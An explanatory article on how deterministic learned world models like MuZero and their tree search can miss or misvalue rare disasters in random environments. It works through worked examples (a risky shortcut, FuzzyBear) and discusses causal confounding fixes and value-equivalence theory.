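# Deterministic learned world models in random environments, and how planners come to overlook rare disasters

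## Planning with a learned model when outcomes are uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a board game, a simulated road or the room around a robot. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Many agents learn only which actions tend to score well, but others also learn to predict what their actions lead to, and use the predictions to compare actions before taking one. Researchers call this second approach model-based reinforcement learning. A learned world model is the neural network, trained on experience, that makes these predictions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems in robotics, driving and games, and points out that a world model only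 has to keep what matters for prediction and control.

Prediction gets harder when one action can have several outcomes, for example because a tyre might burst or another driver might brake. Given a state and an action, a deterministic model returns one next state, while a stochastic model returns a probability distribution over possible next states. In practice, both usually work on a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation, instead of the raw observation. Whether a rare disaster influences the agent's choice can depend on which kind of model it has and how its planner uses the predictions.

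### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A deterministic environment is the special case in which, for every state and action, one next state has probability 1.

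The return is the discounted sum of future rewards on one run:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) shows that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

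The value of a state is the expected return when the agent follows its policy (its rule for choosing actions). Because the value is an average over possible returns, it can be a number that no single run produces.

The best achievable value satisfies a recursive condition, the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

An agent can evaluate an action by weighting the value of each possible next state by its probability, summing the results, discounting the sum and adding the immediate reward. If it then chooses the action with the highest total, it maximises expected return, the standard objective in the field. Murphy describes this as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, and *Biased Dreams* (2026), a paper on how latent world models estimate their own uncertainty, sets up the problem the same way.

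The equation lets the agent choose again after chance has acted, because $V^*(s')$ already accounts for the best action in each $s'$ separately. Murphy gives an example in which an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Going down first gives a reward of 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads, with equal probability, to one of two states. In one state, a second "up" gives 30 and "down" gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A planner that has to fix both moves in advance values "up, up" and "up, down" at 15 each, so it goes down first and gets 20. If the planner instead observes the state before choosing its second move, it can go up first and get 30 every time. It can find this plan only if its predictions keep the two possible states separate.

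### A shortcut and a detour

A single decision is enough to show how rare disasters enter the calculation. An agent stands at a fork. The shortcut pays 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. The detour always pays 4. The trip ends there, so discounting plays no part, and the value of the shortcut is

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = 9.9 - 10 = -0.1.$$

The detour is better by 4.1 on average. If an agent that maximises the average takes the shortcut, either its model is wrong or its search has failed.

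A small error in the model can reverse the decision. With a loss of 1,000, the shortcut looks better than the detour once the estimated probability of disaster falls below 6/1010, or about 0.6%. If the model's estimate is 0.5% instead of the true 1%, the shortcut's estimated value is 4.95 and the agent takes it. An error of half a percentage point would be hard to notice in any overall score for predictive accuracy.

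If the loss falls to 500, the shortcut is worth $9.9 - 5 = 4.9$, which beats 4, so the same planner takes it even with a perfect model and an exhaustive search. It then loses 500 on about one trip in a hundred, although nothing has malfunctioned. The planner already has the exact probabilities, so making it avoid the shortcut would require a different objective rather than better prediction.

The planner switches to the detour once the loss assigned to the disaster exceeds 590. A defender of expected value could therefore reply that if the outcome is really intolerable, the designer should enter a larger loss than 500. But this requires the designer to assign a loss to every disaster in advance, and it doesn't help when the assigned loss is right and the people who would bear it would still rather not gamble.

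### Monte Carlo tree search

One can do the sum at the fork by hand. But in chess or on a road, each action leads to further choices, and the tree of possible futures is far too large to enumerate. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates the values by exploring part of the tree. Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, introduced it in 2006 for Go. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), it improved Go programs from average to advanced amateur level.

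The search starts from the current situation, the root of the tree. Nodes stand for states and branches for actions. Each branch keeps two running figures, the number of visits $N(s,a)$ and the average result so far $Q(s,a)$. One simulation is one pass from the root to a new leaf and back, in four steps:

1. Select. From the root, follow the branches already in the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where $N(s)$ counts visits to the node. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so they get a turn even if their average is poor. The constant $C$ sets how much this bonus counts.
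2. Expand. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a node for the state that the last action leads to.
3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the new state is. The original method plays random moves to the end of the game and takes the final score.
4. Back up. Carry the result $G$ back along the path to the root, and at every branch replace the old average with $(N \cdot Q + G)/(N+1)$ and add 1 to the count.

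When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average, or in some versions the one with the most visits.

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari video games without access to their rules, uses the version most relevant here. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned, deterministic model and the random play-out with a neural network's estimate of value. Their selection formula is somewhat different, but the backup is the same running average.

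Suppose the search at the fork can draw different outcomes for the shortcut, and averages 100 draws. If exactly one draw is the loss of 1,000, the average is −0.1, which is correct. If none is, the average is 10, and if two are, it is −10.2. Each disaster moves the average by about ten points, so the planner's estimate depends on a handful of draws. The branch stores only the average and the count, so one disaster in 100 draws leaves the same record as an action that paid exactly −0.1 every time.

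With unlimited simulations, MCTS converges on the best policy in problems with one agent, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note. MuZero, though, ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Even unlimited search with a learned model would only find the best policy for the model, which may not be the best policy for the world. This difference may have shown up in their tests. In Go, longer searches kept improving play, up to about a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate, but they did not isolate the cause.

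### Chance, hidden state and ignorance

The 1% in the shortcut example could come from three quite different situations, and the remedies differ.

Outcomes can be uncertain because the environment is random. For example, a rock may or may not fall onto the road after the agent has committed to an action, and the present state doesn't determine which. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this stochasticity (also known as aleatoric uncertainty) and stress that no amount of data reduces it. A model can at best learn the probabilities, and only if it is able to represent them. They point out that a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error will learn the mean of the possible next states, which may be a state that never occurs.

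The uncertainty could come from hidden state. Suppose one in a hundred bridges on the shortcut already has a crack on its underside, where the agent's camera does not reach. The outcome is fixed before the agent moves, but identical observations can still lead to different outcomes. This environment is partially observed, meaning that the agent cannot see its full state. Moerland and colleagues note that an agent can recover some of the missing information by remembering earlier observations. If it saw the underside of the bridge from the valley road ten minutes ago, the estimated chance of a crack may move from 1% to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

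Uncertainty can also come from the model's lack of knowledge, which the literature calls epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the agent has taken the shortcut 30 times without a loss, which has a probability of $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74. The simplest kind of learned model is a table of counts, which estimates $T(s,a,s')$ as the fraction of times that taking action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. For the disaster this gives 0/30, so in the model the shortcut always gives a reward of 10. The agent can correct this estimate from experience only by losing 1,000.

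Planning tends to make such errors worse. A planner compares many actions and keeps the one with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions that the model overrates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists this among the main limitations of model-based methods, because the agent can learn to exploit errors in its model for high predicted reward, with potentially catastrophic failures in reality. The textbook also notes that training a model to minimise prediction error is not the same as training it to support good decisions. Murphy gives the example of a network of limited capacity that learns to predict the background of an image but neglects the small moving objects that matter for control, because the background accounts for more of the error. A model would probably predict rare disasters poorly too, because they contribute to the training error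 only on the few occasions when they happen.

An agent can face all three situations at once, and they can be hard to tell apart from the data alone. A log of 1,000 trips with ten losses looks much the same whether rocks fell at random or some of the bridges had cracks.

### Three places where a disaster can drop out

When an agent with a learned model takes the shortcut and loses, we can ask three questions about why it chose that route.

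If the model assigns a loss no probability, or merges it with the ordinary result into a single prediction, the planner cannot take the possibility of that loss into account. The cause may be missing data or a condition the model cannot observe, such as a hidden crack, or the model may be unable to represent two outcomes for one action.

A planner can overlook a rare disaster even when its model gives the disaster exactly the right probability, because a short search may never sample that outcome or follow the branch that contains it. The planner then acts on an average that leaves out the loss. Inspecting the model will not reveal the fault, which lies in the search.

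Expected return weights every outcome, including a rare disaster, by its probability. In the 500-point version of the example, the disaster's only effect is to subtract 5 points from an expected gain of 9.9. People who worry about tail risk, the danger from improbable, very bad outcomes, want the disaster to count for more.

The model, the search and the objective can fail separately, and fixing one does not fix the others. A stochastic model with an accurate 1% branch does not help a search that never samples that branch, and improving the model or the search does not change what an agent that maximises average return does when the loss is 500. To change that, a designer has to replace the average with another target, such as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. An agent that turns down the 500-point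 gamble because of such a target gives up an average of 0.9 points per trip.

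## How MuZero's single prediction handles a random outcome

MuZero's model is deterministic, so it cannot represent a rare disaster as a separate outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues stated that choice and left random transitions for future work. Go, chess and shogi have no random events in their rules. In a random environment, MuZero can still learn the correct average result of its next action, which is enough for some decisions. It goes wrong when a good plan must depend on which random outcome occurs.

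### Three networks

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The representation network $h$ turns the agent's observations so far into a latent state $s^0$. In Atari its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them, and in Go it is the last eight board positions. The dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network $f$ takes any latent state and returns a policy $p$ (a probability for each action) and a value $v$:

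$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps. To get $s^2$, the program applies $g$ to $s^0$ and $a^1$, then applies $g$ again to the result and $a^2$. So $s^2$ depends only on the two actions and what the agent had observed before it began to plan. If the agent considers the shortcut from the earlier example, its search tree gets one node for "took the shortcut", rather than separate nodes for crashing and arriving.

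A large enough latent vector could encode a 1% chance of a crash, so the model doesn't have to choose one of the two outcomes. Schrittwieser and colleagues require a latent state only to be useful for predicting rewards, values and policies, not to resemble any real situation. However, the tree has no way to continue from the crash separately.

### Training on recorded runs

MuZero learns from recordings of its own play. A training example starts at some moment $t$ in a recorded run. The representation network encodes the observations up to $t$, and the training program then gives the dynamics network the next five actions that the agent really took, one at a time. It doesn't pass on the observations that the agent made in between. At each step it compares the model's outputs with three targets from the recording:

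- the reward $u$ that the agent received,
- the search policy $\pi$, which is the share of visits that each action got in the tree search the agent ran at that moment,
- a value target $z$.

In board games the value target is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the next $n = 10$ discounted rewards plus an estimate of everything after them:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

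Here $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the agent's own search computed ten steps later. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, the training loss is the sum of the mismatches:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big]$$

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 runs in which the agent took the same action in the same situation, and ten of them ended in a crash. The model receives identical inputs in all 1,000 cases, so it gives identical outputs, although the targets differ. Under a squared-error loss, which MuZero uses for values in board games, the best single output is the mean of the targets. In Atari, MuZero rescales values and uses a different loss, which matters for extreme outcomes but not for this argument. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* accordingly defines the value output as an approximation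 to the expected return, given the past observations and the actions fed in.

That expectation also depends on which policy chose the actions in the recorded runs, because the returns come from those actions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, lowering MuZero's loss also lowers a measure of the model's errors about that policy's values. The result doesn't guarantee correct values for other policies, which a planner needs in order to find a better policy.

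### The search

At every real step, MuZero runs a tree search from the current latent state. At each node it takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ and $N$ are the running average and the visit count, as before, and $c$ is about 1.25 for searches of ordinary size. $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the action, which researchers call the policy prior. An action with a low prior gets few visits unless its average result is good.

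When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics network computes the new latent state, the prediction network estimates its value, and the program stores both in a new node. Any later simulation that takes the same actions reaches the same node, which already holds an average over the possible outcomes. MuZero's search never samples an outcome, so its estimate for the shortcut doesn't depend on how many crashes happen to be drawn.

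MuZero responds to chance as it acts, because after each search it takes an action, observes the result, and starts a new search from there. It can't respond to chance within a search, where each path through the tree is a list of actions chosen without any new information. Such a list is called an open-loop plan. In a closed-loop plan, each action can depend on what the agent has observed by then. MuZero therefore chooses its actions by comparing open-loop plans, even though its overall behavior is closed-loop.

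### When the average is enough

This difference has no effect at the fork, because the trip ends after a single choice and the agent has no later decision that could depend on whether the shortcut led to a crash. With enough recorded trips, a MuZero-style model would learn values of −0.1 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour, so the agent would take the detour. A deterministic model can therefore lead an agent to avoid a rare disaster, as long as the recordings contain the disaster at its true rate.

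The predicted average return after one action can be right even if more decisions follow, because the recorded agents saw what happened and reacted to it, so their returns already include the benefit of reacting. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the value MuZero learns for the first imagined action correctly models the expected return, and it locates the error at the next action. MuZero is one of the paper's examples of a partial model, which neither takes in nor generates everything the agent observes.

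### FuzzyBear

The paper's main example is a small task called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest, where it meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. The agent sees which bear it has met, then either hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, -0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away.

An agent that decided in advance to visit the forest and hug would earn, on average,

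$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25.$$

An agent that sees which bear it has met before acting can hug the teddy and run from the grizzly, which earns an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. In the AvoidFuzzyBear variant, the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Staying at home is then the best choice, because even perfect behavior in the forest earns only 0.5 on average.

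Now suppose that a model learns from recordings of agents that already behaved sensibly and hugged only teddies. Every recording with the actions "visit, hug" ends with a reward of 1, and every recording with "visit, run" ends with 0. The model receives the actions but not the type of bear, so it learns exactly these two numbers. A planner that compares them with 0.6 for staying at home will choose the forest, because the predicted reward for "visit, hug" is 1. The actual reward will average 0.5 if the planner looks at the bear before deciding whether to hug it, and 0.25 if it doesn't.

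The recordings contain no error. The model has learned the correct answer to a question about the past, namely what reward followed when an agent visited the forest and hugged. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $s_1$ for the bear, $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two actions, $r_2$ for the final reward and $\pi$ for the recorded agents' policy. The model learns

$$p(r_2 \mid s_0,a_0,a_1) = \sum_{s_1} \frac{p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1'\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1')}\; p(r_2\mid s_1,a_1)$$

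By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that the bear was $s_1$, given that the recorded agent chose $a_1$ after meeting it. For agents that hug every teddy and no grizzly, the fraction for the teddy is $(0.5 \times 1)/(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0) = 1$. In effect, the network's prediction uses the hug as evidence about which bear the agent met.

A planner that fixes both actions in advance needs a different quantity:

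$$p(r_2 \mid s_0, do(a_0), do(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,p(r_2\mid s_1,a_1)$$

The notation $do(a_1)$ means that something sets the action independently of the bear. The formula no longer includes the policy $\pi$, and the two bears keep their real probabilities. Rezende and colleagues call the first formula the observational conditional and this one the interventional conditional. The bear is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the reward but is missing from the model's inputs. More data doesn't remove the error, because a perfectly trained model of this kind converges to the observational formula. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the problem in the same terms. Rezende and colleagues also give a medical example in which a model learns that leaving the hospital raises a patient's chance of being healthy.

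Averaging the two learned numbers, weighted by how often the recorded agents took each action, gives the right answer. The agents hugged half the time and ran half the time, so the average is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, which is the true value of visiting the forest for an agent that behaves as they did. The planner instead takes the larger number, which amounts to assuming that choosing to hug guarantees meeting a teddy. A deterministic model of this kind is reliable in deterministic environments, or in simulations that follow the same policy as the recordings, but the purpose of planning is to find actions that depart from that policy.

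Using the interventional formula would remove the false optimism but undervalue the forest at 0.25, the result of the best fixed plan, although an agent that acts on what it sees can get 0.5. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, a planner that relied on this formula would wrongly stay at home.

### Better behaviour makes the model more optimistic

Rezende and colleagues tested how the error depends on the recordings by generating 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and working out what a fully trained model would learn from each. The better the policy, the more the model overestimated what the agent could achieve, while with poor policies it underestimated this.

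They also trained models on recordings in which the agent visited the forest half the time and chose the right action there 90% of the time. The observational formula then gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$ for "visit, hug", still well above 0.6. They trained a new policy only on experience simulated by this model, and it received a reward below 0.6 in the real task, although the model predicted one above 0.6.

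Random exploration weakens the link between bear and action, but a little of it does not solve the problem. Suppose the recorded agent replaces its intended action with a random one (hug or run, equally likely) in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. The prediction for "visit, hug" is then $1 - 0.75\,\varepsilon$. It reaches the correct open-loop value of 0.25 only when all actions are random, and it stays above 0.6 until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.53. It would be unusual to collect data with an agent that ignores the bear more than half the time, and in larger environments such an agent would rarely reach the interesting states.

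The same bias occurs in some recent reinforcement learning methods that have no learned model and instead learn values for short sequences of actions, or "chunks", directly from data. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that these values are unbiased only if the actions in a chunk did not depend on the states in between. The paper derives worst-case bounds on the error from the mismatch between the outcomes in the data and those an agent would get by replaying the same actions without reacting to the states in between. Under the weaker of two conditions on this mismatch, the error in the value estimates is bounded, but the policy learned from them can still lose a constant fraction of the largest possible return. The stronger condition bounds that loss as well. The paper also shows that executing only the first action of a planned sequence and then choosing again, as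 MuZero does, can come close to the best closed-loop policy, but only under further conditions on the environment and data.

### A grizzly one time in a hundred

FuzzyBear can be turned into a rare disaster by changing the odds and the loss. The figures that follow are an illustration calculated here, not results from Rezende and colleagues. The agent now meets a teddy on 99% of visits and a grizzly on 1%, and hugging a grizzly costs 100. An agent that always hugs earns

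$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

Suppose the recorded agents hugged every teddy but were careful with grizzlies, hugging only 1% of them by mistake. A hug then occurs on $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.9901$ of visits, and almost all of those hugs go to teddies. The model's prediction for "visit, hug" is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times (-100)}{0.9901} = \frac{0.98}{0.9901} \approx 0.99.$$

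The true value of always hugging is slightly negative, but the model predicts almost the full reward for hugging a teddy. The disaster barely affects the prediction because the recorded agents were good at avoiding hugging grizzlies. The prediction would have fallen to 0.6 only if they had hugged about 39% of the grizzlies.

This would do hardly any harm to an agent that looks before it acts, if running away carries no penalty. Such an agent goes into the forest, starts a new search when it sees the bear, and runs if it has to. It can earn 0.99 this way, so the model's number is roughly right for the visit, though for the wrong reason. The error in the model's prediction for blind hugging would matter mainly if something prevented the agent from looking or from changing its plan.

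The error does more damage when even the correct response to the disaster has a large negative reward. Suppose that running from a grizzly gives a reward of −50, because the agent gets hurt while escaping. Running is still better than hugging, but the best expected reward from a visit is now $0.99 - 0.5 = 0.49$, which is less than the 0.6 for staying at home.

| | FuzzyBear | Rare grizzly, running is free | Rare grizzly, running costs 50 |
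|---|---|---|---|
| True value of visiting and always hugging | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| True value of visiting, looking and responding well | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Model's prediction for "visit, hug" | about 1 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

The prediction for "visit, hug" hasn't changed, because the recorded agents received the penalty of 50 when they ran. The model has learned to associate that penalty with the action "run", so it predicts −50 for "visit, run". A planner that picks the best sequence avoids the predicted penalty by not planning to run. It compares 0.99 with 0.6 and enters the forest, where on one visit in a hundred it will meet a grizzly and have to run after all. The same could happen with an emergency stop or an evacuation if the recordings contain such actions only after something has gone wrong. The planner would then leave the response out of its plan and so fail to account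 for the harm from the event.

More experience may not correct the mistake, because as long as the agent runs when it sees a grizzly, new recordings will again contain hugs that earn a reward of 1 and escapes that incur a penalty of 50.

### Why MuZero did better than expected

The planner in these examples picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. MuZero's search is more complicated, which partly protects it. In AvoidFuzzyBear, Rezende and colleagues first used expectimax, an exhaustive tree search that averages over chance outcomes and picks the best action at each decision. With the partial model, expectimax consistently chose the forest once the search was deep enough to include the second action. MuZero-style tree search did surprisingly well by comparison, and the researchers examined its search trees in an appendix to find out why.

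One reason is that the value estimate after the first action into the forest is correct. At 0.5, it is lower than the 0.6 for home, which makes further visits to the forest branch less likely, so the search may spend little time on the misleading sequence below it.

The policy prior can also help. After the imagined visit, the policy network has no information about which bear the agent will meet, so its probabilities reflect how often the recorded agents hugged and ran. If fewer than half the bears are teddies, running gets the higher prior, and the search is less likely to explore the overvalued hug. Rezende and colleagues found that MuZero had fewer problems in that case.

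Averaging node values also helps, but only briefly. MuZero's estimate for the forest is the mean over all simulations that went there, including the one that returned 0.5. If the next simulation continues to the hug and returns 1, the mean rises to 0.75, which is already higher than the value of staying at home. More search weakens this protection further, and after 50 such visits the correct estimate has a weight of one fiftieth.

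Rezende and colleagues didn't test a rare disaster, as their bear tasks used teddy probabilities of about one half. If the bear were a teddy on 99% of visits, the policy prior would favour hugging by about 99 to 1, so it would steer the search towards that overvalued action and away from the branch that includes the penalty for escaping. With a large penalty, the first value for the forest would still be correct, at about 0.49, against 0.6 for staying at home. But one more simulation that continued to the hug would raise the average to about 0.74, so the decision could depend on whether the exploration bonus sends the search into the forest a second time.

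In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and Atari Breakout. Even without randomness, the model's value predictions became less accurate as the evaluated policy diverged from the one that had collected the data. The policy prior reduced the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate. The prior may not help in the grizzly example, because the overvalued action there is also the most familiar one.

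Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that averaging values along a simulated path greatly reduced the error in Go, probably because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. In Pong, the errors were consistently biased in one direction, and averaging over more steps made no significant difference. The forest is closer to Pong, since every simulation that ends in a hug overestimates the value. Guei and colleagues also found that play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse when the search grew to thousands of simulations, which they tentatively attribute to accumulated errors in the model.

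If deeper search causes the trouble, a designer could limit the depth. A search that stopped after one action would use only the correct first value. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this might reduce performance across eight tasks. A version of MuZero that looked only one step ahead when computing its training targets, and acted without search, reached a median of 46.7% of full MuZero's performance, on a scale where an untrained policy scores zero. Searching two steps ahead during training worked surprisingly well, even in Go, but "visit, hug" already appears in the tree at that depth.

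### Telling the model what the agent intended

Rezende and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require the model to predict whole observations. In a recorded run, the bear can affect the action only through the agent's own computation. The designer controls that computation and can record an intermediate variable $z$ from it. If the action depends on the agent's state only through $z$, then $z$ blocks the path by which the bear influences the action. Causality researchers call such a variable a backdoor. Giving $z$ to the model as an extra input removes the confounding.

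A convenient choice for $z$ is the intended action, before random exploration has a chance to change it. The model learns to predict how likely each intention is, and what reward follows from each combination of intention and executed action. To value a visit to the forest, the planner averages over the intentions and chooses the best action separately for each:

$$\sum_{z} p(z\mid s_0,a_0)\;\max_{a_1}\; V(s_0,a_0,z,a_1)$$

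In FuzzyBear, a sensible agent intends to hug on half its visits, and on those visits the bear is a teddy. Hugging gives a reward of 1 and running gives 0, so the planner hugs. On the other half, the agent intends to run and the bear is a grizzly. Hugging then gives -0.5 and running gives 0, so the planner runs. The planner correctly values a visit at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, and stays at home for 0.6 instead. The agent's intention works as a label for the bear, although the model never predicts what a bear looks like.

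Suppose grizzlies are rare, escaping one has a reward of −50, and the recorded agents always recognised the bear and hugged a grizzly only when exploration changed their action. They then intend to run on 1% of visits, and for those visits the planner has to choose between −50 for running and −100 for hugging. The forest is therefore worth $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-50) = 0.49$. This value includes the −50 because the planner can no longer avoid it by leaving "run" out of the plan.

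In a tree search, this requires chance nodes, where the search draws an intended action from the model's probabilities. Later stochastic versions of MuZero are also built on chance nodes. Using the intended action keeps the number of extra branches small, since each chance node needs only one branch per action.

The repaired model solved AvoidFuzzyBear with expectimax, where the original partial model had failed. Rezende and colleagues also tested both in MiniPacman, a small maze game whose ghosts move at random, and trained all the models on data from the same policy. The original model earned visibly less with either kind of search. The repaired model, with MuZero-style search, found a much better policy than the one that produced the data. They also tested the models in a three-dimensional maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. The repaired model's simulations correctly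 contained food about half the time, while the original model's were too optimistic.

The repair has drawbacks when disasters are rare. The model can learn the effect of an action under a given intention only if the recorded agents sometimes took that action. To learn that hugging a grizzly loses 100, it needs recordings of agents that meant to run but hugged instead. If a grizzly appears on 1% of visits and exploration turns 1% of escapes into hugs, such a recording occurs once in 10,000 visits, and the agent loses 100 each time. In the maze experiment, even the repaired model became too optimistic late in training, when the policy was more deterministic. Rezende and colleagues recommend keeping some random exploration to prevent this.

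The intention also has to carry information about the outcome. If the recorded agents acted at random, their intentions carry no information about the bear, and the planner can do no better than the fixed plan worth 0.25. The planner learns the value of reacting to a disaster only from agents that already reacted to it in some way. Rezende and colleagues limit their claim to changes in the agent's policy. If grizzlies become more common after training, the model will keep predicting them at the old rate.

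## What a model that is right on average leaves out

In FuzzyBear, the deterministic model learned the wrong average, but a single predicted state can also represent the right one. The theoretical case for deterministic models is stronger than this example suggests. Problems arise from the losses designers use in practice, and also when an agent must account for more than the average.

### Models that only get the values right

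Grimm and colleagues introduced the idea of value equivalence in 2020. Their definition compares one step of lookahead in the model with one step in the real environment. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, one step of lookahead is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

where the policy chooses the action $A$ and the environment determines the next state $S'$. The same formula with the model's rewards and next states gives $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. A model is value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v$ for every policy and function in the set.

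Value equivalence only requires the averages to match. At the fork, a model in which the shortcut always gives a reward of −0.1 is therefore value equivalent to the real shortcut, which has a 1% risk of disaster. An agent that maximises expected return takes the detour in both cases.

If the set contains every policy and every function, only an exact copy of the environment qualifies. *Proper Value Equivalence* relaxes the requirement by comparing only value functions. A model is proper value equivalent if every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state. Such a model can be badly wrong about the environment's dynamics. In a gridworld called Four Rooms, one of these models allowed diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't, yet every policy had its correct value because the differences balanced out.

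A policy that is optimal in a proper value equivalent model is also optimal in the real environment, as long as the model gives the correct values for all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state). This is a strong argument for leaving detail out of a model, but the condition is hard to meet. If the model gives the wrong values for even one policy, that policy may be the best one, and the planner can miss it. MuZero's loss covers only the policy that produced the recordings. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero on the values of its stored past policies, its median score over 57 Atari games rose slightly but significantly.

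The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model with one next state per action can qualify. If the model's forest always contains a teddy, "always hug" has a value of 1 instead of 0.25, and if it always contains a grizzly, the value is −0.5.

### One state that stands in for many

The task is easier if the model has to match only one value function. Oh and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a deterministic latent model could be enough, even in a random environment. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues proved this under some conditions in *λ-models* (2023). The result appears again as Proposition 5 in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025).

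The conditions are mostly about continuity. The space of states has to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and connected, meaning that it forms one piece without gaps. The probabilities of the next states have to change continuously with the current state. The encoder $\varphi$, which turns a state into a latent state, has to be continuous and give different states different codes, and the value function $V$ has to be continuous as well. Then there is a function $f^*$ that returns a single latent state for each input, such that

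$$V\big(f^*(\varphi(x))\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\varphi(x'))\big] \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

where $x'$ is the random next state. The formula leaves out the action, but the result also holds with an action as a second input.

The proof uses the intermediate value theorem. The average on the right lies between the values of the worst and best states, inclusive. A continuous function on a connected space takes every value between its extremes, so at least one state has exactly the average value, and $f^*$ can return that state. A standard theorem then guarantees that one can make this choice for all inputs together in a mathematically well-behaved way.

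Suppose the car's possible states after the fork range continuously from undamaged, worth 10, to wrecked, worth −1,000. One state in between is a car with a dent, worth exactly −0.1. A model that predicts this dent on every trip gives the shortcut its true expected value, although no trip ends with such a dent. If the only possible states were "undamaged" and "wrecked", no state would be worth −0.1 and the proof would fail. Neural networks partly avoid this problem, because a continuous value network must output −0.1 somewhere on the line between the latent vectors for those two states.

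The proposition shows only that a suitable function exists, and Voelcker and colleagues warn that learning it may be very hard. In FuzzyBear, for instance, a stand-in state whose best action is worth 0.5 would have led the planner to stay home, but training on the recordings gave hugging a value of 1.

The stand-in also depends on the value function, which the agent revises throughout training. If the estimated value of a dent changes from −0.1 to −3, for example, the model has to learn to predict a different state.

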